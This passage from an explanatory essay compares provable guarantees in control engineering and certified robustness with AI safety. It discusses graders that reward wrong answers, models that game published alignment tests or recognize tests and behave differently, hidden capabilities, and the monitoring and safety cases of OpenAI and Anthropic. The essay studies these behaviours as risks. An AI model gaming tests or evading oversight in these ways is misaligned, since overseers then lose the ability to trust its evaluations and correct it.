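
can alter the label. The factor √2 allows for one score falling while the other rises. With K = 1 and m = 0.5, for example, the label is safe against any change smaller than about 0.35. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that such a certificate requires only a single pass through the network. It is therefore almost free once the network has been trained, and the cost lies in the accuracy lost during training.

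Researchers measure this trade-off with certified accuracy, the share of test images whose predicted labels are correct and certified at a given distance. *LipNeXt* (2026) collects the following results for earlier networks, as percentages.

| Images | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL Large | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL X-Large | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 |
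| CIFAR-100 | SLL X-Large | 47.8 | 36.7 | 22.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 | 12.1 |

*LipNeXt* extends the approach to networks with billions of weights and improves on nearly all earlier results on these data sets. The exception is CIFAR-10 at a distance of 108/255, where AOL's 49.0 per cent remained the best result in the comparison. Ordinary networks without certificates label more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

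The certified changes are tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 255. A distance of 108/255 allows one value to change by 108 levels, or every value by about two. Photographing the same object from another angle changes the image far more, so the certificate does not apply to the new photograph.

Like the privacy proof, the certificate requires no model of the world, because it follows from the weights and scores alone. It cannot prove that the predicted label is correct. Certified accuracy measures correctness only because people have labelled the test images.

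### The missing error signal

None of these guarantees ensures that a model does what its developer wants, whereas an autopilot's proof ensures that the aeroplane follows the pilot's command. That proof requires a tracking error that the autopilot can measure and a reference model that defines the right response at every moment. The designer must also know at least the direction of each action's effect, such as which way the ailerons turn the aeroplane.

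In pretraining on text, the actual next word serves as the reference, the loss measures the error, and backpropagation computes how each weight affects the loss. But the reference is only what people wrote, so a model that followed it perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes and malice.

Developers describe the behaviour they want in written rules, which specify it much less precisely than an equation such as dxₘ/dt = −4xₘ + 4r would. Many answers to a question can be acceptable, and two careful readers may disagree about which ones are. In later stages of training, people or other models therefore grade the answers, and the grade replaces the measured error.

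A proof that the measured error will reach zero does not guarantee that the true error will, because the measurement may be faulty. If an aeroplane's roll-rate sensor always reads 0.5 too high, the autopilot brings the reading to the commanded value, as the theorem guarantees, but the true roll rate is 0.5 too low. A grader's mistakes are worse than a constant sensor error because they depend on the answer. Training rewards answers that the grader wrongly approves along with the good ones.

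The same problem affects tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training simply taught its models to game the published tests. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

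The effect of a model's answer is uncertain too. Backpropagation computes how changing a weight changes the answer, but not what happens when a person acts on the answer or a computer executes it. The same explanation of a software flaw can help one reader repair it and another exploit it. This is like not knowing which way an aircraft will roll when its ailerons move, a case that the usual proofs for adaptive control exclude.

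*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes one possible source of a better error signal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, hopes to track the structure that training adds to a network and use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. This method could reveal failures too rare to appear in tests. If a model fails catastrophically once in a billion uses, a million test runs have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including a failure.

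Winer presents this process as a hope, and several parts of it are still research problems. The estimate would also have to stay accurate while the model trains to lower it. Otherwise training could lower the estimate without lowering the risk, just as it can raise a grade without improving the answer.

### The debate on guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes explicitly supplying what such a proof needs. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to show that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. For the autopilot, the world model would be the equation dx/dt = ax + bu, the specification would be a limit on the tracking error, and the verification would be the Lyapunov argument. The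 guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers of critical infrastructure have to meet strict safety standards, and argue that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. They conclude that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence. At present, outsiders often have to show that a system is dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that systems with guarantees could remain competitive with systems that have none.

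The history of adaptive control is a strong reason to doubt the world model. In Rohrs's counterexample, a small extra lag in the plant made a correct proof inapplicable. An assistant that talks to millions of people would need a world model that includes how those people think and act, and no existing model of this is nearly as accurate as an equation for roll rate.

The specification can fail in a similar way, because a proof does not protect against harms the specification omits. If the specification limits the temperature in a chemical plant but not the discharge into a river, a system can satisfy it while poisoning the river. "Do not harm people" covers both cases, but nobody knows how to turn it into a formula a verifier could use.

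The size of the proof is probably a less lasting obstacle, because AI systems increasingly write long proofs that a computer can check. Verification may therefore take much less effort, but this does not make the premises more accurate.

One reply to these objections is to narrow the claim to domains such as power grids and chemical plants, where physics provides a usable world model and operators already know many of the limits that matter. Engineers can also verify what an AI system produces, such as a program or a control plan, without verifying the system itself. A checker that rejects every unsafe plan works however the network produced it, much as clipping and noise protect privacy whatever gradient an example produces. This seems the most promising use of the framework, but it doesn't cover open-ended conversation and research, where nobody can list the unsafe outputs in advance.

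A designer can also allow for errors in the world model by using ranges instead of exact values. The proof must then hold for every value in those ranges, which usually makes the bound weaker or the system more cautious. If measurements fall outside the ranges, a simpler controller can take over, as the conventional controller could in the F-15 tests. That works only where a safe fallback exists and there is time to switch to it.

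Cotra argues that it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing AI companies' safety claims, because the claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants independent investigators to form hypotheses about risk, test them and publish as much of the evidence as possible. She still expects that the industry will probably need shared, enforceable standards.

Adaptive control offers some support for this view. Engineers learned from Rohrs's simulations which assumption of the stability proofs mattered in practice, and other researchers then found errors in the first simulations because they could examine the details. But the simulations were informative partly because the theorems had precise assumptions. Companies could make their claims more precise now, even if nobody can prove them yet.

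### How developers argue for safety in 2026

Developers rely on several layers of protection for their most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes isolated computing environments for models under research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and more safeguards against misuse once the model is public. OpenAI calls this "defense in depth", meaning that if one layer fails, another should still protect people. These measures can limit the damage if a model's training has gone wrong, provided the model cannot get around them.

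Tests and monitoring also provide evidence about the model itself. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed sets of test questions, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers search for bad behaviour. It also discusses each method's limits, including the possibility that a model recognizes a test. A million test conversations without a failure suggest a failure rate below three in a million, which still allows almost 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. That bound does not apply if the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them.

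Some developers now try to combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, as is already done in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

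Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), completed in August, is an example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and general misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment. Smaller claims support larger ones, as in a proof, but the steps are judgements of likelihood, and new evidence can weaken any of them.

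Four lines of evidence support the claim about unnoticed misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and direct tests of them. Suppose each one alone cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of five. Together they would cut the odds by a factor of 625 if they were independent, but perhaps by little more than five if all four depended on tests that a model could recognize. Anthropic lists greater test awareness than expected among the limitations of its argument.

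Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the stated evidence supported the claims but could not check the evidence itself. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, but METR expects different terms for future reviews.

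The claim about hidden capabilities may be the hardest to maintain as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. If a model could cause a catastrophe, its developer would have to rely on evidence that the model would not try to, or that the safeguards would stop it.
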